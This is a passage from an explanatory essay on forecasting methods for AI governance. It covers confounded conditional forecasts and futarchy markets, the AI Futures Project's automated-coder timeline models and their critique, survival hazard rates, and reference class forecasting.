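The check works best if the forecaster gives P(Y) first and cannot see it while giving the other three numbers. Otherwise most people will do the sum and adjust an answer to fit. Two quicker tests each need only three of the four numbers. P(Y) must lie between P(Y|A) and P(Y|not A), and it can't be smaller than P(A) × P(Y|A).

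By the second test, the superforecasters' unconditional 8% and conditional 18% in the METR pilot are consistent only if they gave AI at most a 44% chance of outdoing humans on month-long projects (0.08 ÷ 0.18). The experts' unconditional 20% and conditional 20.5% are stranger, because success on month-long projects would hardly change the chance of acceleration. If they gave AI a 50% chance of that success, their answers would imply a 19.5% chance of acceleration without it.

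Those figures are group medians, however, and medians can break the law of total probability even when no individual does. In this invented group, every member is consistent:

| | A | Y if A | Y if not A | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Third forecaster | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Median | 50% | 90% | 10% | 20% |

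The first three medians imply a 50% chance of Y, but the median forecast for Y is 20%. Survey organizers should therefore check each person's answers before combining them.

Consistency also limits how much an answer can settle. If two consistent people agree on how likely a condition is, they can't expect that learning whether it holds will, on average, bring their forecasts closer together. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. A yes would shrink the gap between their medians from 12 points to 2.5. But if each median came from one consistent person, and both gave a yes a 30% chance, a no would leave the expert at about 20% and the superforecaster at about 4%, widening the gap to 16 points.

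### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of effect

An official who chooses a policy by comparing P(Y|A) with P(Y|not A) can choose the wrong one, even when the forecaster is consistent and well informed.

Suppose that the danger from AI is high in 30% of possible worlds. Governments pause AI development in 60% of the high-danger worlds and in 10% of the others. In high-danger worlds, the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a pause and 40% without one. Elsewhere it is 1% with a pause and 2% without. Among 10,000 worlds, this gives:

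| | Worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| High danger, pause | 1,800 | 360 |
| High danger, no pause | 1,200 | 480 |
| Low danger, pause | 700 | 7 |
| Low danger, no pause | 6,300 | 126 |

Catastrophe occurs in 367 of the 2,500 worlds with a pause (14.7%) and in 606 of the 7,500 without one (8.1%). A pause halves the risk in every world, but catastrophe is nearly twice as common in worlds with a pause because governments mostly pause when the danger is high. Danger is high in 72% of the worlds with a pause and in 16% of the rest.

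The 14.7% is the right number for someone who hears on the news that governments have paused and wants to know how worried to be. Before the news, the overall risk was 9.7%, and the pause is evidence of danger. It is the wrong number for a government deciding whether to pause, because the decision doesn't change how dangerous the technology is. Statisticians write the number that the government needs as P(Y|do(A)), the probability of Y if someone brings A about. To calculate it, the forecaster weights each kind of world by how common it is overall, not by how common it is among worlds with a pause:

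$$P(\text{catastrophe}|\text{do(pause)}) = 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.067$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe}|\text{do(no pause)}) = 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.134$$

Once the forecaster divides the worlds by level of danger, the forecasts correctly show that the pause halves the risk. This works only if nothing else affects both the decision to pause and the chance of catastrophe. If competent governments are quicker to pause and also better at preventing catastrophes in other ways, the forecaster has to divide the worlds by competence as well.

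In a survey, the simplest remedy is to say how the condition comes about. "Suppose that governments pause AI development in 2028" invites people to imagine what frightened the governments. Specifying that a court halts development on a point of law unrelated to safety avoids this. The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" needs the same care, because someone who learned in 2040 that nobody had ever slowed AI down might conclude that AI had never become alarming, and so had probably progressed slowly. The AI Futures Project presumably wants readers to imagine the world as it is, but without the slowdowns, which gives earlier dates.

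### Using markets to choose a policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to make decisions, and he later named their use in government "futarchy". Open Philanthropy (2014), a funder of charity and research, published an example in which an aid organisation runs a market on how much each project it is considering would cut deaths in a region, then funds the projects predicted to cut them most. Hanson also wanted markets on the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves.

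A government could run the same kind of market on a pause. One contract would pay $1 if a catastrophe happens, with a refund if governments do not pause. Another would pay the same, with a refund if they do. In the example above, well-informed traders who could not see the level of danger would price the first at 14.7 cents and the second at 8.1 cents. A government that followed these prices would reject the pause because it appears to raise the risk, when it actually halves it.

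*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made this objection with an invented case about a presidential election, and Dynomight repeated it in *Prediction market does not imply causation* in 2022. One of Dynomight's later examples concerns an American no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders pricing the risk of nuclear war would consider possible clashes between American and Russian forces, but also that a president who declares a no-fly zone is feeling belligerent and may do other dangerous things. The price would combine the effect of the no-fly zone with what the declaration reveals about the president.

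Dynomight argues that promising to follow the prices doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, so A is the better choice. The coin with the higher price when the market closes is flipped, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Traders on the other coin get their money back. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the close, they will pay far more than 59 cents for it, because they win if it always lands heads and get a refund if its price collapses on news that it always lands tails.

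Bolton Bailey then ran this as a real market and, twenty-four hours before it closed, revealed what coin B was. Before the reveal, traders had bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight predicted, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. After the reveal, traders corrected the prices before the market closed.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in these cases are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the prices and is then used to make the decision. Without such information, the bias disappears. Hanson would therefore let people with inside knowledge trade, and would announce the moment of decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, a new market could open before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

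These remedies would work in the pause example. If the government published the level of danger before trading began, the prices would be 20 and 40 cents in a high-danger world and 1 and 2 cents in a low-danger one, and both pairs favour a pause. But in practice the government might hold secret test results that it would not publish or let its staff trade on, and in a crisis it could not wait for a scheduled decision. The flaw looks much more serious for an emergency decision about AI than for a company's choice of chief executive, where it may well be minor.

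One commenter on Dynomight's essay offered a narrower defense of the markets. Traders can safely bid too much for an option only while it seems likely to lose, because they expect a refund. Once the bids are about to make it win, traders who think it overpriced have a reason to sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the best option may still have the highest price. Dynomight replied with the example of the two coins, where the worse coin can have the higher price until traders learn what kind of coin it is.

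Changing the payouts can't solve the problem either. Dynomight proves this for markets that refund all bets when the final price is below some threshold. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the bets stand and disagree only about what would happen when the bets are refunded. Both would then pay the same for a contract under any payout rule, so no one can tell from the price which of them thinks better of the policy overall.

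### Making some decisions by lottery

Choosing at random breaks the link between the decision and the decision-maker's private information. It also removes a temptation to lie that arises when an organisation always takes the action with the best forecast, because a trader can then influence which forecasts get tested. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some markets of this kind, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen can make honest forecasting pay, while still heavily favouring the most promising actions. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) credits the idea to Chen and colleagues.

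*Replication Markets* (2020) proposes that traders bet on whether the results of published studies would hold up if the studies were repeated. The organisers can afford to repeat only a few. If each study had a 5% chance of selection, bets on the selected studies would pay twenty times as much, to make up for bets on the rest, which pay nothing. Traders then have as much reason to think carefully about an obscure study as about a famous one. An agency that could inspect only one AI company in twenty could use the same method to get a forecast for all of them.

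Policies are harder to choose at random. Hanson notes in *Decision Selection Bias* that cancelling a planned change at random does much less harm than imposing an unwanted one, and suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In the pause example, a lottery would cancel 125 of the 2,500 pauses. Danger is high in 72% of the worlds where the pause is cancelled, the same share as where it goes ahead. Comparing the two groups therefore shows the pause's true effect, which is to lower the chance of catastrophe from 29.4% to 14.7%.

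The contract has to name the lottery, though. A contract on "no pause" would mix the 125 worlds where a pause was cancelled with the 7,500 where governments never planned one, and its price would rise only from 8.1 to 8.4 cents. One of Hanson's readers similarly asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the random decision itself.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* argues that an organisation can limit how much it randomises by running markets on many proposals, carrying out a random one in a thousand to settle the bets, and using the remaining prices as advice. That could work for small, repeatable policies, such as ways of testing models or training inspectors, but not so well for a worldwide pause, because there is only one to decide on and governments are unlikely to leave it to a lottery. For decisions like that, Dynomight would still run conditional markets but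 treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically.

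## Putting a date on a capability milestone

Many conditions in AI governance depend on when a capability arrives. For example, a law may need to be in force before AI companies automate their own research. Forecasters derive such dates from a trend. They choose a quantity that can be estimated today, set the level that counts as arrival, fit a growth curve and put a range on each input. Then they calculate the date thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from those ranges.

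### A date from three numbers

The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project includes a version of this method, simple enough to do by hand, that estimates when the automated coder will arrive. It extrapolates the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes software engineers at AI companies faster. A speed-up of 1x means that AI doesn't help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder, the gain, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and a speed-up of 20x when the automated coder arrives.

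The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25 \text{ doublings}$$

$$4.25 \times 5 \text{ months} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from the middle of August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

None of the three inputs is a direct measurement. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimates averaged 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment between the two.

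The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the company's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respects think growth is slower. The surveys are hard to compare because the first figure is a median among people picked for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. If staff exaggerated the gain by the same proportion both times, the doubling time would still be right, but the starting level would be too high.

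The 20x speed-up is the least direct of the three. The AI Futures Project's full model gives 32x in the median case, which the forecasters lowered because the model ignores the possibility of using AI on tasks it does less efficiently than people. One reader of the project's update objected that making programmers faster is different from working without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing all the work. That may be true, but the speed-up can't confirm it. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, engineers would be 20 times as fast, but the company would still need the people who did the other 5%.

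### Which input moves the date

| Change to one input | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Arrival at 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Speed-up now 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, or less than four months. Changing the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. The starting level matters as much as the doubling time only if one takes METR's higher figure at face value, which means rejecting both METR's caution about that figure and the Anthropic surveys.

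The forecast therefore depends most on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling about every five months until 2028. The main evidence for this assumption is a pair of surveys taken seven months apart.

### From one date to a range of dates

A forecaster who uses only the median inputs gets one date and can't tell how wrong it might be. Suppose instead that she considers three doubling times and three current speed-ups, with the chances shown in brackets, and keeps the threshold at 20x. The table gives the number of months until the speed-up reaches that threshold.

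| Doubling time | 1.5x now (25%) | 2x now (50%) | 3x now (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (25%) | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 months (50%) | 26 | 21 | 16 |
| 8 months (25%) | 42 | 34 | 26 |

If the two inputs are independent, the chance of each cell is the product of its row and column chances. The 42-month result in the corner, for example, has a chance of about 6%. When she sorts the nine results and adds up their chances, the median is still 21 months. The 10th percentile is 15 months and the 90th is 34, so the 80% interval runs from November 2027 to June 2029. The interval extends about twice as far after the median as before it, mainly because the gap between the slowest and middle doubling times is twice the gap between the middle and fastest.

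A computer simulation does the same with continuous ranges and thousands of random draws. It also treats the inputs as independent, which affects the result. Suppose the forecaster thinks that slow growth and a low current speed-up always go together, because both would follow if AI helped engineers less than they believe. Then only the cells with 11, 21 and 42 months are possible, and the interval stretches from July 2027 to February 2030.

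### The model behind AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario came with a more elaborate model of this kind. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches it when 5% of its computing power can run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

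The first method, time-horizon extension, started from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, while Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than the ones they sell.

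Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave these 50% and 40%. Both gave 10% to a slower curve.

With Lifland's inputs, the choice of curve roughly halves the wait. He counted a year of work as 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to ten years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that takes 73 months. On the faster curve, n doublings take

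$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45 \times (1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

which comes to 37 months when n is 16.3. Both figures leave out any acceleration from AI helping with research, which the model added afterwards to every curve.

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, began by estimating when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, the set of day-long research tasks. It then added the months of progress needed to get from that benchmark to real work at an AI company. Lifland preferred this method because it dealt with the differences between tests and real work one by one. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own estimates. The table gives everyone's medians, in months at the 2024 pace of progress:

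| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic about longer tasks, which METR measures, and more pessimistic about everything else. Its forecasters pointed out that AI agents taking RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Real projects rarely have a score to check, and what the people involved want is unclear and keeps changing. The forecasters also thought that an AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make a change, and that developers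 might struggle to generate training data that complex.

Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His overall forecast was later, 2030, because he allowed for things the models left out. FutureSearch's overall median was 2033.

### The critique of the curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the first method, much of the second, and the code.

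The main target of the criticism was the faster curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, as the formula above shows. The time horizon then becomes infinite, regardless of its starting length or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add about 36 doublings. This would delay the arrival of a superhuman coder by more than 13 years if each doubling took a constant 4.5 months, but by eight months on the faster curve. A Reddit user who made this change in the forecast's actual code found that the most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

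Lifland replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the probability of the faster curve, because the case for that curve is weaker at short horizons. In a May 2025 revision, he made the switch to faster growth more likely as horizons lengthen. This addresses the problem with starting horizons of nanoseconds, but growth still follows the same kind of curve after the switch.

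The 10% was also a guess, and the original model had no range for it. With Lifland's other inputs, the 37 months become 51 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and 28 if it takes 15% less. He added a range in the same revision, but the range moved his median by only a month, as one would expect when it extends in both directions.

We can't tell from METR's measurements which curve is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points then available. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This seems to me the most damaging point in the critique, because it applies to any forecast that extends such a short record that far, including one made with a better curve.

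The write-up and the code also differed. In the write-up, a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores reaches the level of the best human in 2026, but the code never used that curve. It used a range of dates entered by each forecaster, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the ranges in one of the write-up's tables. A graph on the AI 2027 website had a similar problem, because no version of the model had produced it. Its caption also described each doubling as getting 15% easier, not 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

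Running the model backwards exposed an error. The model implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the 2024 pace, although Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The error was in the step that raised AI's contribution to research from its current level to its level when the superhuman coder arrives. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 now and by 8.5 at the end, the forecasters meant the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway through. The code didn't subtract 1 from the multipliers before interpolating, so it got 3.06, and AI sped up research far too early in the simulation.

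### What the forecasters accepted and what they still defend

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted this error, which had made the median about nine months too early. They paid titotal $500. They also conceded that they should have checked the model against the past and had joined the parts of the second method badly.

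The corrections, together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest single change, 13 months, came from modelling diminishing returns to research more carefully, which was unrelated to the shape of the curve.

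The forecasters still defend the faster curve, and now think it deserved more than 45%. They argue that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. They also argue that very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

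Part of the disagreement is about what a time horizon is. An infinite horizon suggests to titotal a task that would take a person forever, which makes no sense as a target. The forecasters mean that the AI can do any task people can do, however long it takes them. On that definition their first argument is sound, but it shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point before AI surpasses people at everything. The bend could come in 2026 or long after the automated coder arrives. The forecasters acknowledged in their original write-up that the argument might have little bearing on the range of horizons in the forecast.

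Lifland and titotal also disagree about how to use such models. According to titotal, nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and plans should be robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland agrees that plans should be robust, but points out that people can't avoid the question by refusing to give numbers. Someone who enrols in law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it won't upend legal careers soon.

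### One model, three ways to set the level

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The project said at the time that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point.

The new model forecasts effective compute (computing power and algorithms combined), and the automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. Nobody can measure that level in advance, so the forecasters infer it from another trend they can track, which serves as an anchor. By August 2026 they had three anchors.

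The original metric, time horizon, is easier to measure than the coding speed-up and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does, but it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

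Unlike the three-number version, this model calculates the coding speed-up at arrival instead of taking it as an input. The forecaster enters the current speed-up, how fast the gain is doubling, and how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. From these, the model calculates how much effective compute AI would need to do all the tasks alone. The doubling time shortens as arrival approaches.

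The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. They guess what revenue would be when the automated coder arrives. If that guess is too low by a factor of ten, the forecast date is about 15 months too early, assuming sixfold annual growth. Readers also objected that wider adoption can raise revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition can hold revenue down while capability grows.

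The forecasters give the most weight to the coding speed-up because they are less uncertain about how large it must be for the milestone to count as reached. Kokotajlo gives it about half the weight.

### Why three matching dates are weaker evidence than they look

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors. He had guessed the inputs before working out the results, and he took the match as a reason to be slightly more confident.

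However, the anchors set only the required level of effective compute. The same model then converts each level into a date, using the same assumptions about data centres, researchers and AI's help with research. If data-centre construction slows, all three dates move later. The inputs also overlap. Anthropic's staff supplied much of the evidence on the speed-up, its sales influenced the revenue estimate, and its models were among those that set the recent time-horizon trend. In each forecast, one person chose all the inputs. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland saw the three-number model's results before choosing his speed-up inputs.

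Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the error in each method has a standard deviation of 12 months:

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap between two methods | 17 months | 8 months |
| Standard deviation of the error in the average of all three | 7 months | 11 months |

Methods that share errors agree more closely than independent ones, but averaging them barely improves the forecast. Close agreement is therefore partly a sign that the methods are related. A forecast from people who use neither this model nor Anthropic's data would be a better test.

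### The forecasts of August 2026

These are the three forecasters' dates for the automated coder, all on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

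The 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, the medians are 26 months apart, and the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. The forecasters nearly agree on how soon the automated coder could arrive, but they disagree about how long it could take if current trends don't continue. An official preparing for an early arrival can use any of the three forecasts, but one who wants to know whether a law will still be useful in 2040 has to choose among them.

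Much of the spread comes from adjustments the forecasters made outside the model. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's judgment and alignment may improve more slowly than its technical skill and so hold back the speed-up. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, because his instinct to do so had proved right in 2025. He also thinks a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model and moved his date a month earlier, because he judged that events were going about 75% as fast as in AI 2027, a pace that would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027.

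A commenter on a forum copy of the AI Futures Project's update noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not moved closer together, even as the forecast dates approached. One of the forecasters agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two work on the same model and see the same evidence, so their forecasts evidently depend a lot on judgment.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Some of the sceptics' case rests on the project's own figures. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, noted that the project estimated the speed-up from AI at only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted for that point. The project put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project attributes part of the shortfall in the speed-up to having since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.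 Even so, the speed-up was the measure furthest behind, which gives forecasters who trust it most reason to worry.

By November 2026, after a new METR estimate of how much AI was accelerating progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected even the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. He agreed with moving towards earlier dates but worried that some people were going too far, since past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration can shift a date a great deal. In the three-number model, likewise, changing the doubling time by one month moves the date of the automated coder by more than four months.

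Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, gave different reasons in a Guardian interview, reported in January 2026 by Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He said many people had moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, and that AI would need far more practical skills to cope with the real world. He also expected real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society. Uneven performance directly affects the date for an automated coder, because a company still needs its engineers while AI fails at a few essential tasks. Inertia matters less for that date, since an automated coder only has to work inside one company, but it could add years to a forecast of AI's effects on the rest of society.

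## Estimating how long a phase will last

A planner who knows roughly when a capability will arrive still needs to estimate how long other things will take or last, such as a committee finishing a technical standard, a company's lead over its rivals, or a pause that has to hold until researchers have done their work. The same arithmetic applies to all of these, but the evidence is far better for some than for others.

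### A constant yearly hazard

The hazard rate is the chance that a state of affairs ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. If the yearly hazard h never changes, the chance of surviving t years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

A pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. If the yearly chance of collapse doubles to 10%, the chance of lasting ten years falls to about 35%.

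| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 10 years | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 7 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

A plan that needs a 90% chance of ten unbroken years requires a hazard of about 1% a year or less. The same formula can be used to check a forecast. The planner in an earlier example gave an agreement a 40% chance of lasting ten years, which implies a hazard of nearly 9% a year. If 9% seems wrong for a single year, the planner has a reason to revise the 40%.

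### Hazards that change with age

When the hazard differs from year to year, the forecaster multiplies the chances of surviving each year. Suppose a new inspection agreement has a 20% chance of collapse in its first year, 10% in its second and 5% in each later year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 48%, but once it has survived the first two, its chance of lasting the remaining eight is 66%. A falling hazard makes sense where the parties find out early whether an arrangement works, and where staff, budgets and habits then build up around it.

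A rising hazard is a reasonable assumption when pressure to end a phase builds over time. During a pause on large training runs, chips and algorithms may keep improving, so breaking the pause gets cheaper every year. If the hazard starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points a year, the pause has a 73% chance of lasting five years. If it lasts that long, its chance of lasting another five is 42%, so a forecast that reused the 73% figure would be far too high.

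The hazard can also appear to fall with age even when no agreement is getting stronger. Suppose half of all agreements are solid, with a yearly hazard of 5%, half are fragile, with a yearly hazard of 20%, and nobody can tell them apart at the signing. After five years, most of the fragile ones have collapsed. About 70% of the survivors are solid, and the average hazard has dropped from 12.5% to 9.5%. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind an agreement is should therefore become more confident in it the longer it survives.

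### The planning fallacy

For a project, the formula gives the chance that the work is still unfinished, which people usually underestimate. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. They attributed it to what psychologists now call the inside view, in which planners work through the steps of a particular project. The alternative is the outside view, in which they look at how long similar projects usually take.

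The inside view goes wrong partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. If there are ten possible problems, each with an independent 5% chance, the builders avoid all of them only about 60% of the time, by the same calculation as for the ten-year pause. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a margin for delay seldom fixes this, because planners start from the original date and don't move far enough from it.

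In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross surveyed 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would finish, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible.

| | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| As well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
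| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| As badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

More than half of the students missed their own worst-case date. The averages also leave out four students who hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later, so the typical delay was longer than the table shows.

Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who multiplied every best estimate by 1.6 would have been about right on average.

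In a later study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about problems that might come up. The students were 84% sure of finishing on time, but only 44% did. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience with their predictions. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time overestimated how long the work would take. An outsider's estimate is therefore useful as a second opinion, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

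### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into a procedure that governments could use. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes its three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases.
2. Find out how the results in that class were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution, and read off the figure that matches the risk the planner will accept.

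For example, among 172 road projects, 40% had cost overruns of at most 10%, and 80% had overruns of at most 32%. A ministry that will accept a one in five chance of exceeding its budget should therefore add 32% to its estimate. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that half of rail projects overran by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%, while half of large dams overran by more than 26% and a fifth by more than 99%. A planner who compared only the medians would think dams safer than rail, even though the worst fifth of dams overran by far more. This method works for schedules as well as costs.

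A planner usually also knows something about the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky suggest starting from the average of the class, m, and moving only part of the way towards one's own estimate, x:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + \rho\,(x-m)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the actual results. Suppose an official expects a new AI inspectorate to open in 12 months, while similar agencies took 30 months on average. Without records, she can estimate ρ by asking how often she could tell which of two agencies would open first. If she would be right 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.6 × (12 − 30), or about 19 months. Her range should be √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, times as wide as the range for similar agencies, so what she knows about this inspectorate narrows the range by only a fifth.

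Britain adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland as later users, and quotes Kahneman calling the method the single most important piece of advice for making forecasts more accurate. Adoption and praise don't prove that the method is accurate, and Kahneman and Tversky had warned that nobody had systematically tested their own version.

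Many of the durations that matter in AI governance depend on committees, ministries and company teams, which are not new, so forecasters can find reference classes for them despite the common objection that nothing like AI has happened before. Kahneman and Tversky did accept that some questions are nearly unique, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia. Forecasters can also compare how far an AI standard and a bridge each overran its plan, even though comparing their costs would not be useful, because overruns depend largely on how realistic the planners were.

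This reply is weaker for a technological lead, because the length of a lead depends on the technology. The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years, while Google has led internet search for more than twenty. A forecaster who can't say which case AI resembles should try several reference classes and report the whole range of estimates.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. The law describes the duties in general terms, so companies were expected to rely on harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Joint Research Centre, the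 Commission's science service, explains that providers who follow a standard are presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has assessed and published that standard.

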